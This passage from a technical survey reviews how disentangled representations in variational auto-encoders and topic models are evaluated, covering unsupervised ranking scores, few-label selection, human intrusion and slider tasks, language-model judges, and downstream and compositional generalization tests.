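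For step 3, Duan and colleagues fit a lasso regression that predicts each latent variable of one run from all the latent variables of the other. Let R(a, b) be the size of the weight that connects variable a of the first run with variable b of the second. The score for the pair is

[ Σ_b max_a R(a,b)² / Σ_a R(a,b) + Σ_a max_b R(a,b)² / Σ_b R(a,b) ] / (d₁ + d₂).

The outer sums include only active latent variables, here those with a rate above 0.01 nats, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of active variables in the two runs. In the two-test model, suppose both runs find arithmetic and reading ability. Each variable then matches one variable in the other run with a weight of 1, and the score is 1. If one run finds the 45-degree rotation instead, all the weights are 0.707. Each of the four terms is then 0.5/1.414, and the score is 0.35.

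Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, including many that Locatello's group had trained. The rank correlation between UDR and four recovery scores averaged 0.54, and rose to 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The recovery scores had a correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR did almost as well as another recovery score would have. The correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 across methods, data sets and versions of UDR.

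UDR needs several runs per setting, but not necessarily 50. For β-VAE on dSprites, its correlation with the β-VAE classifier was 0.51 with five partners per model and levelled off at about 0.61 with 30. UDR rankings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the fairness of classifiers built on the latent variables, compared with an average of 0.72 for the recovery scores. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposes another way to rank variational auto-encoders without labels and reports that the resulting rankings correlate well with performance on later tasks.

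### How runs can agree on the wrong answer

Agreement between runs shows that training favours certain axes, which need not match the true factors. Suppose arithmetic and reading ability have a correlation of 0.8 in the two-test model. The test scores then vary most along their sum (variance 1.51) and least along their difference (variance 0.49). Training a linear model with an ordinary encoder favours these two directions. With the noise variance at its true value of 0.36, every run would find the same two latent variables, one for general ability and one for relative strength in reading. Every pair of runs would get an agreement score of 1, although each latent variable mixes arithmetic and reading equally.

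Whether this counts as a wrong answer depends on what the practitioner wants. Duan and colleagues see it as an advantage that UDR doesn't require one particular list of factors, because colour, for example, can be described equally well by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. But a practitioner who needs a separate variable for arithmetic ability couldn't tell from UDR whether the model has one. Duan and colleagues also limit their argument to data that nobody has designed to mislead the method. This excludes the altered images of Zietlow and colleagues, which drew β-VAEs away from the true factors, and it is unclear how far natural data meet the condition.

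Runs can also agree because they all miss the same factors. If every run with a strong penalty stores only an object's horizontal position, each has one active latent variable, and they match perfectly. Duan and colleagues found that models learning only some factors often scored higher than those learning all of them. They suggest comparing models with the same number of active variables.

UDR can also give a good model a low score. If the two abilities are independent and equally variable, training has no preferred axes, and different runs end up at different rotations. A single run that happened to separate arithmetic from reading would score low because the other runs wouldn't match it. UDR therefore can't find one good model among many bad ones. It also assumes that each factor is a single number and that a latent variable rises or falls steadily with it, which excludes orientation through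 a full circle.

### How few labels are enough

If a person can recognize the factors, labelling a few examples may be easier than training dozens of extra models. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how many labels this takes. For each method, they trained 36 models without labels, scored how well each recovered the factors on 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and picked the best. They then re-evaluated the models on 10,000 other images. They trained 23,040 models in total on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

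With only 100 labelled images (0.01% of dSprites, 0.5% of Cars3D), MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the models much as most of the scores computed with all the labels did. SAP was less reliable with so few images, partly because it trains a classifier for each factor, and car type in Cars3D has 183 possible values. It improved considerably with 1,000 images.

Imprecise labels did little harm, whether every factor was reduced to at most five values or each label had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. Labelling only two of the factors worked somewhat less well. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately.

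They also used the labels in training, adding a term that pushes each latent variable towards one labelled factor. With 100 labelled images, 90 for training and ten for choosing a model, this beat training without labels and then using them to choose a model in 70.5% of comparisons. When only two factors were labelled, the two approaches tied with 100 images, but training with labels did better again with 1,000. A network trained only on the labelled images did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled ones.

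These numbers are encouraging, but "100 labels" means 100 images with every factor labelled, which is 500 judgements for the five factors of dSprites. Whoever labels the images also has to know what the factors are. If a biologist labels the size and shape of cells, the score won't show which model has found a third property that nobody expected, and that property may matter most to someone hoping to discover factors.

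### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can now suggest the factors as well as label them. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a benchmark for sequences such as videos, where some factors stay fixed (a person's hair colour) and others change over time (a facial expression).

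The procedure starts by showing the vision-language model pairs of videos and asking how they differ. A language model groups the answers into factors and drops the rare ones. The vision-language model then proposes a short list of values for each factor and picks one for every video. It also judges trained models. The software swaps some latent variables between two videos and decodes the result, and the vision-language model identifies which property changed.

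Barami and colleagues checked the labels against human annotations of 100 clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of real videos of people talking:

| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.92 |
| Hair colour | 0.84 |
| Hair style | 0.81 |
| Lighting | 0.72 |
| Shirt colour | 0.63 |

They attribute the low figures for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which affects people too. The error rates are still much higher than the 10% noise in the few-labels experiment. A latent variable that followed the true shirt colour perfectly would match the machine's labels only 63% of the time. Errors that depend on another factor would do more damage than random ones. If the labeller tends to call any shirt in a dim room black, the labels for shirt colour and lighting become correlated, and a perfectly disentangled model looks entangled.

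Barami and colleagues also ranked the models in their benchmark twice, once with machine labels and once with the true factors, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. However, they did this only on Sprites (animated cartoon characters) and 3D Shapes, whose factors are far easier to see than the lighting in a real video. They also compared only a handful of methods, and the best was well ahead of the others on Sprites.

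The same check wasn't possible on VoxCeleb because even the strongest method in the benchmark produced blurry faces there, and swapping the sex of two speakers also changed other things, such as the background. Until some models do well on real videos, nobody can check whether machine labels can be used to identify the good ones.

### An index with no labels at all

The Latent Space Separation Index, from Lang, Rahman and Liu's *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), does not use factors. It measures whether different latent variables affect different features of the data, such as different spreadsheet columns or pixels.

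To compute it, they move one latent variable through a range of values, keep the others fixed, and record how much each decoded feature varies. This gives a table A with a row for each latent variable and a column for each feature. They repeat this for several training runs, usually ten, match the latent variables across runs, and average the tables. The index is

c₁c₂ × Σ_{k<j} Σ_i | |A_ki| − |A_ji| | / Σ_{k<j} Σ_i ( |A_ki| + |A_ji| ),

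where k and j are latent variables and i is a feature. The fraction is 1 if no two latent variables affect the same feature and 0 if they all affect every feature equally. The factor c₁ lowers the index if the strongest entries of the table cover only some of the features, and c₂ lowers it if one or two latent variables account for most of the effect.

In the two-test model, arithmetic and reading ability each affect one score, so the index is 1. In the rotated model, all four entries of the table are equal, so the index is 0. The unrotated model therefore scores higher whichever factors are real, just as it does under the varimax rule. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call the index a "non-causal proxy" and say that a causal interpretation generally requires known factors, interventions or further assumptions.

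They compared the index with the β-VAE and FactorVAE classifiers on two artificial data sets, with six methods on each. They describe the relationship as consistently monotonic, meaning that classifier scores always rise with the index, but their results don't quite fit that description. On the smaller data set, which has 15 features and four factors, β-VAE came last by the index but third by the FactorVAE classifier, and DIP-VAE-I came third by the index but last by the β-VAE classifier. The rank correlations work out to about 0.65, close to Duan and colleagues' average for UDR, but they rest on only six methods. On the larger data set, five of the six methods scored 0.99 or 1.00 on both classifiers, so the comparison shows little except that β-VAE failed.

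The index can also depend on how the analyst fills in the table. Lang and colleagues propose predicting each latent variable from the features by sparse regression instead. On statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, the decoder-based index was higher for β-VAE than for their own method (0.197 versus 0.132), but the regression-based index was lower for β-VAE (0.404 versus 0.455).

The decoder-based scores on real data were low, at most 0.184 on MNIST and 0.116 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Lang and colleagues attribute such scores partly to overlap between the underlying factors, since one gene can take part in several biological processes. With images, overlap is hard to avoid even when the latent variables are perfect. In dSprites, for example, an object's horizontal and vertical positions both affect the pixels over most of the picture. A model that stored each position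 in its own latent variable would therefore have two nearly identical rows in its table, and the index would score them as entangled.

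## Can people understand the recovered factors?

A model can do well on every score described so far and still have latent variables that its users can't understand. Researchers test whether people understand the latent variables by giving them a task that should be easy if they do and hard if they don't. The best-known tasks come from work on topic models, and a later one covers images and time series.

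Barkhof and Aziz used a topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), as a reference model. In such a model, a document's latent variables are its topic proportions, for example 60% finance and 40% health. The topics come without labels, so people usually read each topic's most probable words to decide what it is about.

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tasks to measure whether people could make sense of topics. Earlier papers on topic models had mostly reported held-out likelihood and printed a few sensible-looking topics as further evidence.

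In the first task, word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so it doesn't stand out just because it is rare. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they have to guess.

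The model precision of a topic is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σ_s 1(i_s = w).

Here S is the number of people, i_s is the word that person s picked, w is the intruder, and 1(·) is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives an average precision of 1/6. Precision can fall below that if one of the topic's own words looks out of place. For example, the top words of one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder.

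The second task, topic intrusion, tests the topic proportions. A person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics according to the model, and the fourth, the intruder, is chosen at random from the improbable ones. For an article about buying films online, the lists might begin with "film, movie", "computer, internet", "sell, store" and "farm, rice", with the last as the intruder.

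The score for this task is the topic log odds. If θ_d(k) is the share of topic k in document d according to the model, the score is

TLO = (1/S) Σ_s [ log θ_d(intruder) − log θ_d(topic picked by s) ].

The score is zero if everyone finds the intruder, and wrong answers usually make it negative. For example, suppose the intruder has a share of 0.1% and two of eight people pick a topic with a share of 10% instead. Each mistake contributes log(0.001/0.1) = −4.6, so the average over all eight people is −1.15.

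### Better predictions, worse topics

Chang and colleagues compared three models with different assumptions about the topic proportions. LDA treats the proportions as nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to appear together, as genetics and disease might. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) puts no prior on the proportions and fits them separately for each document.

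They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, and held out 20% of the documents. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then did the two tasks, with eight workers per job. The first six rows of the table give the average log-probability of a held-out word, where higher is better:

| | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
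|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 topics | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times*, 100 topics | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times*, 150 topics | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia, 50 topics | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia, 100 topics | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia, 150 topics | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |
| People finding the intruder word | usually best | usually worst | worse with more topics |
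| People finding the intruder topic | generally better than CTM | usually worst | generally better than CTM |

CTM has the best likelihood in three of the six rows. On a second measure of prediction, the average rank a model gives to the words that occur in a document, it is best in five. But people understood its topics least, and across all the fitted models, higher likelihood went with lower model precision. The gains in likelihood were small, though. CTM's largest lead over LDA, 0.039 nats per word, makes each word about 4% more probable on average.

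Chang and colleagues suggest that word intrusion may have been an unfair test of CTM. CTM finds related topics, so the intruder for one topic may come from a similar one. If the topic is painting and the intruder comes from a topic on sculpture, the intruder is hard to spot even when both topics are good.

Later evidence suggests that this effect exists but is small. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) ran word intrusion on six kinds of topic model. People found the intruder less often when its meaning was closer to that of the topic's words, but the correlation was only −0.145 across 330 questions, and correcting for it did not change the ranking of the models. The study did not include CTM, so the effect could be larger there.

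The explanation also fits topic intrusion poorly. Topics that are related in CTM tend to have high shares in the same documents, so a topic closely related to a document's main topics would rarely be its intruder.

For topic intrusion, the scoring formula is another possible explanation. Chang and colleagues fitted LDA and pLSI with smoothing that works like adding one word from every topic to each document. The average *New York Times* article had about 120 words after filtering, so with 50 topics no share could fall below about 0.6%. CTM has no such floor. If a person picked a topic with a share of 30% instead of the intruder, that answer would add −3.9 to the sum when the intruder's share was at the 0.6% floor, but −8.0 if CTM gave the intruder a share of 0.01%. CTM could therefore get a worse score from the same answers. Chang and colleagues don't report how small CTM's shares were, so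 we can't tell how much this mattered.

Chance is a third possibility. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that such comparisons need at least 15 people per topic to detect differences reliably, and Chang and colleagues had only eight. This is a good reason to distrust a small gap in any one row, but it is less of a problem for the overall pattern, which combines 300 topics per model in each collection and appears in both tasks.

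### Replacing people with word counts

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for automatic substitutes. The usual one is topic coherence, which measures how strongly a topic's top words go together in a large reference collection of text. Its most common version uses normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b,

NPMI(a, b) = log[ P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] / (−log P(a,b)),

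where P(a,b) is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text. Suppose each word appears in 1% of the stretches. If they appear together in 0.01% of them, as independent words would, NPMI is 0. If they appear together in 0.1%, it is 0.33, and if they always appear together, it is 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, checked this approach on the topics from Chang and colleagues' experiment. They also trained a program to find the intruder word from how often the words occurred together. Averaged over all of a model's topics, the program's results correlated with human precision at 0.83 to 0.95, provided that the reference texts came from the same source as the topics. For single topics, the correlation was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups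 of people. The model-level correlations come from just nine models per collection, and averaging over many topics removes much of the noise.

This success was on classical models, but most later papers used neural ones. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models that claimed better coherence and found that none had included a human evaluation. They then compared LDA with two neural models, one of which, Dirichlet-VAE, is a variational auto-encoder for text. Dirichlet-VAE clearly scored best on NPMI. People found intruders more often in Dirichlet-VAE's topics but gave higher ratings to LDA's topics.

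To measure how often such mistakes happen, they drew pairs of random sets of 50 topics and treated each set as the output of a different model. In 31–48% of the cases where one set scored significantly better on NPMI, human judgments showed no such difference. For C_v, another popular measure, the error rate was about a fifth at its best setting.

Automatic measures give high scores to topics made up of rare words that often appear together. People said they knew the words in over 90% of the questions about LDA's topics but only 70% of those about Dirichlet-VAE's. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose considerably, but the automatic measures still exaggerated the differences between models.

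Prouteau and colleagues found an even sharper disagreement when philosophy students looked for intruders in topics from 16,917 philosophy of science articles. Top2Vec, a method that groups documents by numerical representations of their meaning, had the highest automatic coherence of the six kinds of model, but students found its intruders least often, 69% of the time. They found intruders most often, 90% of the time, for BERTopic, a similar method with the second-lowest coherence.

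The ranking changed again in a new task, where students saw eight words and had to say whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec ranked first, probably because its topics shared almost no top words. The students' agreement on this task was only fair, so this ranking is less certain.

### Language models as judges

Language models can do the same tasks as people, at much lower cost. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the 300 topics that people had judged for Hoyle and colleagues. In one task it rated how related a topic's words were, and in the other it looked for the intruder. These are the rank correlations with the human results:

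| Judge | Rating the words | Finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C_v | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Other people | 0.65 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT was almost as good as people at rating. On intrusion, it found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they succeeded on different topics. Similar averages alone therefore don't show that a language model can replace human readers.

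Stammbach and colleagues used ChatGPT to choose the number of topics for document collections that people had already sorted into categories. ChatGPT's ratings of the topics' word lists did not track how well the models matched those categories. Topics can have sensible word lists even when the model sorts the documents badly. Having ChatGPT label each topic's top documents and checking whether they got the same label worked better.

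Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, built this lesson into a test that follows the way social scientists use topic models. Each annotator completes three steps for one topic:

1. Read seven example documents and 15 keywords, and write a label for the category they seem to share.
2. Look at seven new documents and rate from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label.
3. Rank the new documents by how well they represent the category.

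A topic does well if people's ratings and rankings put new documents in the same order as the model's topic proportions do. The study tested eight topics from each of three models, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of US bills. LDA, by then about 20 years old, matched people's judgments best. A newer neural model came second. BERTopic came last, and several of its topics put documents in an order that ran opposite to people's. NPMI did not predict which topics would do well, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01.

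When language models did the three steps in place of people, the best correlations with the human ranking of topics were about 0.5 on Wikipedia and 0.3 on the bills. No single language model was best throughout, so these figures somewhat overstate how well they did, because the best model was picked after seeing the results. The correlation between one person and the average of the others was 0.34–0.41 on Wikipedia and only 0.09–0.18 on the bills. The language models were therefore about as good as one more annotator, who is not a very reliable judge of topics. Hoyle and colleagues also note that disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic, which a single language model can't provide.

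Other recent methods also have a language model judge documents. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the keywords that a topic model and a language model each produce for the same document. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) has a language model repeatedly pick which of two topic models describes a document better, then uses a formula to turn the wins and losses into a score for each topic model.

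### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

A list of words can describe a topic, but most variational auto-encoders have continuous latent variables with no vocabulary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead has people adjust the latent variables directly.

The computer takes two sets of latent values from real data and decodes both. One output is the target, and the other is the starting point, which the user can change with one slider per latent variable. The user tries to reach the target as quickly as possible. A question ends when the two outputs agree closely enough (90% on the artificial data sets and 75% on MNIST), and the user may skip it after 30 or 45 seconds. Someone who knows what each slider does can set them one after another instead of searching by trial and error.

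Ross and colleagues used dSprites, MNIST and Sinelines, a set of artificial time series of the form

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase of the curve. For dSprites and Sinelines, they compared a plain auto-encoder, a variational auto-encoder and a model whose latent variables were the true factors. Fifteen people tried all three models on each data set. On MNIST, which has no recorded factors apart from the digit, each model had its own group of 15 people. All the models in the table have five continuous latent variables, except that the last two also or instead use a discrete variable for the digit:

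| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Targets reached | Difficulty (1–7) | Error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | plain auto-encoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| dSprites | variational auto-encoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines | plain auto-encoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines | variational auto-encoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 | 59.6 |
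| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| MNIST | plain auto-encoder | – | – | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| MNIST | variational auto-encoder | – | – | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The error is the squared difference from the target, summed over the user's attempt, so lower is better. InfoGAN is a generator trained to fool a second network, with an extra term that ties some of its inputs to visible features of the output.

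On the two artificial data sets, the share of targets people reached ranks the models in the same order as DCI and MIG. This only modestly supports the two scores, because there are just three models per data set and one of them is perfect by construction. The other columns agree less well. Both variational auto-encoders have a DCI of 0.40, but people found the one for dSprites much harder to use. In a small pilot study, a user found it confusing that two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally. The Sinelines model had separate sliders for slope and height.

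On MNIST, the model trained with digit labels did best, so the result doesn't show that training without labels produces variables that people understand. Ross and colleagues probably understated its lead by excluding anyone who reached no target. With ten latent variables, this kept 88% of the people who used the labelled model but only 42% of those who used the plain auto-encoder. The reported success rates were 71% and 35%, but counting the excluded people as complete failures would lower them to about 62% and 15%.

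Users might also do well because a model can produce only a few different pictures, which makes the target easy to match by accident. Ross and colleagues argue that this is not the main explanation, because people did better with the labelled model than with the ordinary β-TCVAE, even though the labelled model reproduced a wider range of digits, judging by its lower reconstruction error.

### What latent traversals hide

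Papers on disentanglement usually show latent traversals, rows of decoded pictures in which one latent variable increases while the others stay fixed. If the object grows across a row and nothing else changes, the reader concludes that the variable controls size.

Ross and colleagues used a second task to test how much people learn from such pictures. Users saw one output and had to say whether a particular latent variable was low, medium or high. To help them decide, they could look at traversals or at groups of examples with low, medium and high values. Each version of the task had 15 people per data set.

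Ross and colleagues set a strict significance threshold because they ran 435 tests, and none of the differences between models passed it. Some differences were also the opposite of what was expected. On Sinelines with grouped examples, people were right 81% of the time with the plain auto-encoder and 65% with the true factors. The auto-encoder's examples were so alike within each group that users could match them by eye, a method one user described as "blind trust" in visual matching.

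The layout of the pictures also affects how well people understand a factor. With traversals of dSprites, people judged vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures.

A traversal also holds the other latent variables fixed, so it can miss how variables interact. In Sinelines, if the amplitude z₃ is 0.01, changing the frequency can move the curve by at most 0.02 at any point. The traversal looks flat, so a reader might conclude that the frequency variable is unused. With an amplitude of 1, the change would be easy to see. When authors print only a few rows, readers can't tell how typical their chosen starting points are. Traversals can also hide differences that show up in the scores, as they did for Locatello and colleagues' two Shapes3D models.

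### Sensible but false, true but baffling

People may understand a factor that doesn't exist. Given sliders for the rotated two-test model, users would learn within seconds that one controls general ability and the other controls a leaning towards reading, and they would hit nearly every target. If arithmetic and reading are really separate abilities, users would have understood the wrong factors. The confusing diagonal sliders on dSprites suggest that false axes are sometimes harder to use, but that depends on whether the mixture matches an idea people already have.

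Morstatter and Liu (2018), in *In Search of Coherence and Consensus*, worry that people may also be able to find some meaning in any group of words. Word intrusion reduces this risk because people must pick out the word that doesn't belong, but it doesn't test whether the topic fits its documents. In the ProxAnn study, LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because none of the model's other topics fit better. People could agree on what such a topic meant and still find that the document didn't belong to it.

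A test can also make a true factor seem harder to understand than it is. On the static task with dSprites and Sinelines, people did little better than chance on rotation and phase, although both are true factors. Values near 0 look almost the same as values near a full turn. With sliders, people using the true factors reached 75% and 83% of their targets, so the static display accounts for at least some of the failure.

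Whether people understand a topic also depends on what they know. One topic from the *New York Times* had top words such as "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", and another had "mourns", "board of directors" and "esteemed". Only 23% of people found the intruder in each, but the topics match the newspaper's regular property listings and death notices. Chang and colleagues had already removed proper nouns from their texts because early participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. A historian might have found those names the most useful part of a topic.

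Morstatter and Liu therefore also measure consensus, or how well the categories that people assign to topics match known categories of the texts. This can expose a topic that seems sensible but is false, though like the recovery scores it requires the true categories in advance. Without them, even agreement between users is limited evidence that a latent variable captures a real factor. All five people who explored the MNIST model trained with digit labels independently described one slider as some kind of rotation or skew. They had learned what the decoder does with that latent variable. Testing whether real handwriting varies in the same way would require measuring the slant of real digits and comparing it with the encoder's values.

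## Do the recovered factors help with later tasks and in scientific work?

Researchers test whether latent variables help with a later task, such as sorting microscope images, by using them as the input to that task. Someone who only wants the images sorted may not need to understand the variables. Scientists often also want to learn what produced their data, and latent variables can help with prediction while misrepresenting that process.

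### Testing a frozen encoder

The usual test has four steps:

1. Train the generative model on data without labels, then freeze the encoder so that it can't change any further.
2. Run some labelled examples through the encoder and keep the mean of each latent variable.
3. Train a small predictor, such as a linear classifier, to get the label from these means.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples, then repeat the test with fewer labelled ones.

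If the encoder kept learning, it could pick up information that the generative model had missed. The predictor has to be small because a large network can undo almost any scrambling of the factors.

If a predictor trained on the latent variables reaches 85% accuracy, that result means little without baselines. The analyst can train the same predictor on the raw data or on the output of an encoder with random weights, and can train a full network from scratch on the labelled examples. With simulated data, training the predictor on the true factors shows roughly how well a perfect representation would do.

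Even perfect accuracy on a later task doesn't show that the latent variables are the true factors. In the two-test model, suppose the label is whether a student's arithmetic ability is above average and the analyst can see the latent variables exactly. One threshold on the original variable z₁ always gives the right label, while one on the rotated variable w₁ is right only 75% of the time. But a linear classifier on both rotated variables can undo the rotation and is always right, just as the rotated model had a perfect linear R². The result also depends on the label, since an encoder that ignored reading ability would do just as well on this task.

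### Solving picture puzzles

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable gain in efficiency when the later task was simply to predict the factors. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) uses a harder task modelled on a type of IQ test. The computer gets a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and picks the missing picture from six candidates. In every row, one to three factors stay constant; for example, all three objects may have the same colour. The wrong candidates are altered versions of the right one that break this rule.

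They trained 360 encoders without labels on modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, using six methods, six regularization strengths and five seeds. For each frozen encoder they trained ten networks to solve the puzzles, 3,600 in all. These networks compare the pictures in pairs and combine the results into a score for each candidate.

The task was hard to learn directly from pixels. Baseline networks trained from scratch did poorly on average even after 100,000 training steps, and some got stuck giving every candidate the same probability. Baselines given the true factors did well after only a few steps.

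Up to about 20,000 steps, encoders with higher β-VAE and FactorVAE scores led to clearly better accuracy. The link was slightly weaker for DCI disentanglement and much weaker for MIG and SAP. This suggests that modularity helped more than compactness, which makes sense for a task that involves checking whether two pictures share a colour or a size. By 100,000 steps, the scores no longer predicted accuracy well, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted it better. With enough puzzles, the networks could apparently use entangled variables as long as those variables contained the necessary information.

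Van Steenkiste and colleagues call the early stage the few-sample regime, but each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000. A biologist with 500 labelled images can't assume the same benefit. The result is also a correlation across encoders that differed in other ways. Some may have stored more information, though the mostly good reconstructions make this less likely.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with encoders trained on pairs of related images. The models that reconstructed their training pairs best led to better puzzle solving, but again only when there were few puzzles to learn from.

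### New colours and real photographs

People also hope that disentangled variables will keep working when conditions change. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* with a million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. The seven factors were the finger's three joint angles and the cube's rotation, colour and position in two directions. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations never occur and the factors are not independent.

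They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them on pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one factor. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled models, and 29% of those trained this way had a DCI disentanglement above 0.99. Among the models trained on pairs, the ELBO and the reconstruction error also correlated closely with DCI and MIG, so a practitioner could pick a well-disentangled model without labels. Locatello and colleagues had found no way to do this for models trained on single pictures.

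Dittadi and colleagues then trained predictors for every factor except colour. In one test, they trained the predictors only on red cubes and tested them on seven other colours that were in the encoder's training data. More disentangled models gave smaller errors. The link was strong when the predictor was a set of decision trees and mild when it was a small neural network.

The two-test model shows why trees would benefit. Suppose a tree learns to predict arithmetic ability from students whose reading ability is exactly average, so z₂ = 0. A tree given z₁ and z₂ never uses z₂, because z₂ doesn't vary, so it keeps working for other students. A tree given w₁ and w₂ may use only w₁, because either input alone determines arithmetic ability during training. If it does, its prediction is one standard deviation too high for a student whose reading ability is one standard deviation above average.

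The advantage shrank when the pictures were new to the encoder itself. The correlation between disentanglement and accuracy was weaker for cube colours the encoder had never seen, and minor at best for 1,809 real photographs of the same robot. Adding noise to the pictures while training the encoder helped much more. With that noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range. So disentanglement helped the predictors but did little to help the encoder generalize to unfamiliar pictures.

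### New combinations of familiar factors

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested variational auto-encoders on combinations of factors missing from their training data. Highly disentangled models succeeded when training had left out just one combination of all the factors, such as a square of one size and orientation at one exact position. They failed when training had left out every example of a particular combination of some factors, such as all squares on the right of the picture, even though they had seen squares elsewhere and other shapes on the right.

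This could happen because the encoder puts the new picture in the wrong part of the latent space, or because the decoder can't draw it. Montero, Bowers and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). The 2021 experiments had already pointed partly to the decoder. Montero and colleagues found the same failures when they supplied perfectly disentangled latent values directly, so improving a recovery score could not have fixed them.

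Models can also fail at recognizing combinations of factors, not just at drawing them. The experiments in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) used several hundred variational auto-encoders and more than 1,000 classifiers, which had to identify combinations of shape and size from the latent variables. Every model was accurate on randomly chosen test pictures, but accuracy on combinations held out of training was generally low and often no better than chance. A random test set alone would not have revealed this failure.

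The question remains open. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes it as debated and points out that Montero's group tested only models trained without labels and models with a separate slot for each object. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. In dSprites, for example, rotating a heart changes the picture differently from rotating a square.

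### Which failures damage which tasks

A particular kind of model failure may ruin one task without affecting another. In *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020) linked some failures of ordinary variational auto-encoders, whose encoders output uncorrelated normal distributions, to the tasks they affect.

They built small artificial data sets, most with one latent variable and two observed ones, so that they knew the true model. To rule out poor training as the cause, they started five of every ten training runs at the true model and kept the run with the best ELBO. If that run still ended at a wrong model, the wrong model must have had a better ELBO than the true one.

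The ELBO can favour a wrong model because it combines the misfit to the data with the encoder's error. Suppose z is a patient's underlying condition, and the symptom x is |z| plus some noise. Patients with z = 1 and z = −1 have the same symptom, so the true posterior has two peaks, which a single normal distribution can't match. A decoder that only rises with z can produce the same distribution of symptoms, and its posterior has one peak, so training favours it. But all patients with the same symptom then have similar latent values, which no longer distinguish the two conditions.

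Sometimes no simpler model fits the data, and training produces a model that fits less well. Yacoby and colleagues used a data set with several clusters of points around a circle and measured the distance between each model's samples and the real data. The ordinary model's distance was 0.361, and it spread points across the gaps between clusters. Training on the importance-weighted bound, which in effect allows a more flexible encoder, reduced the distance to 0.057.

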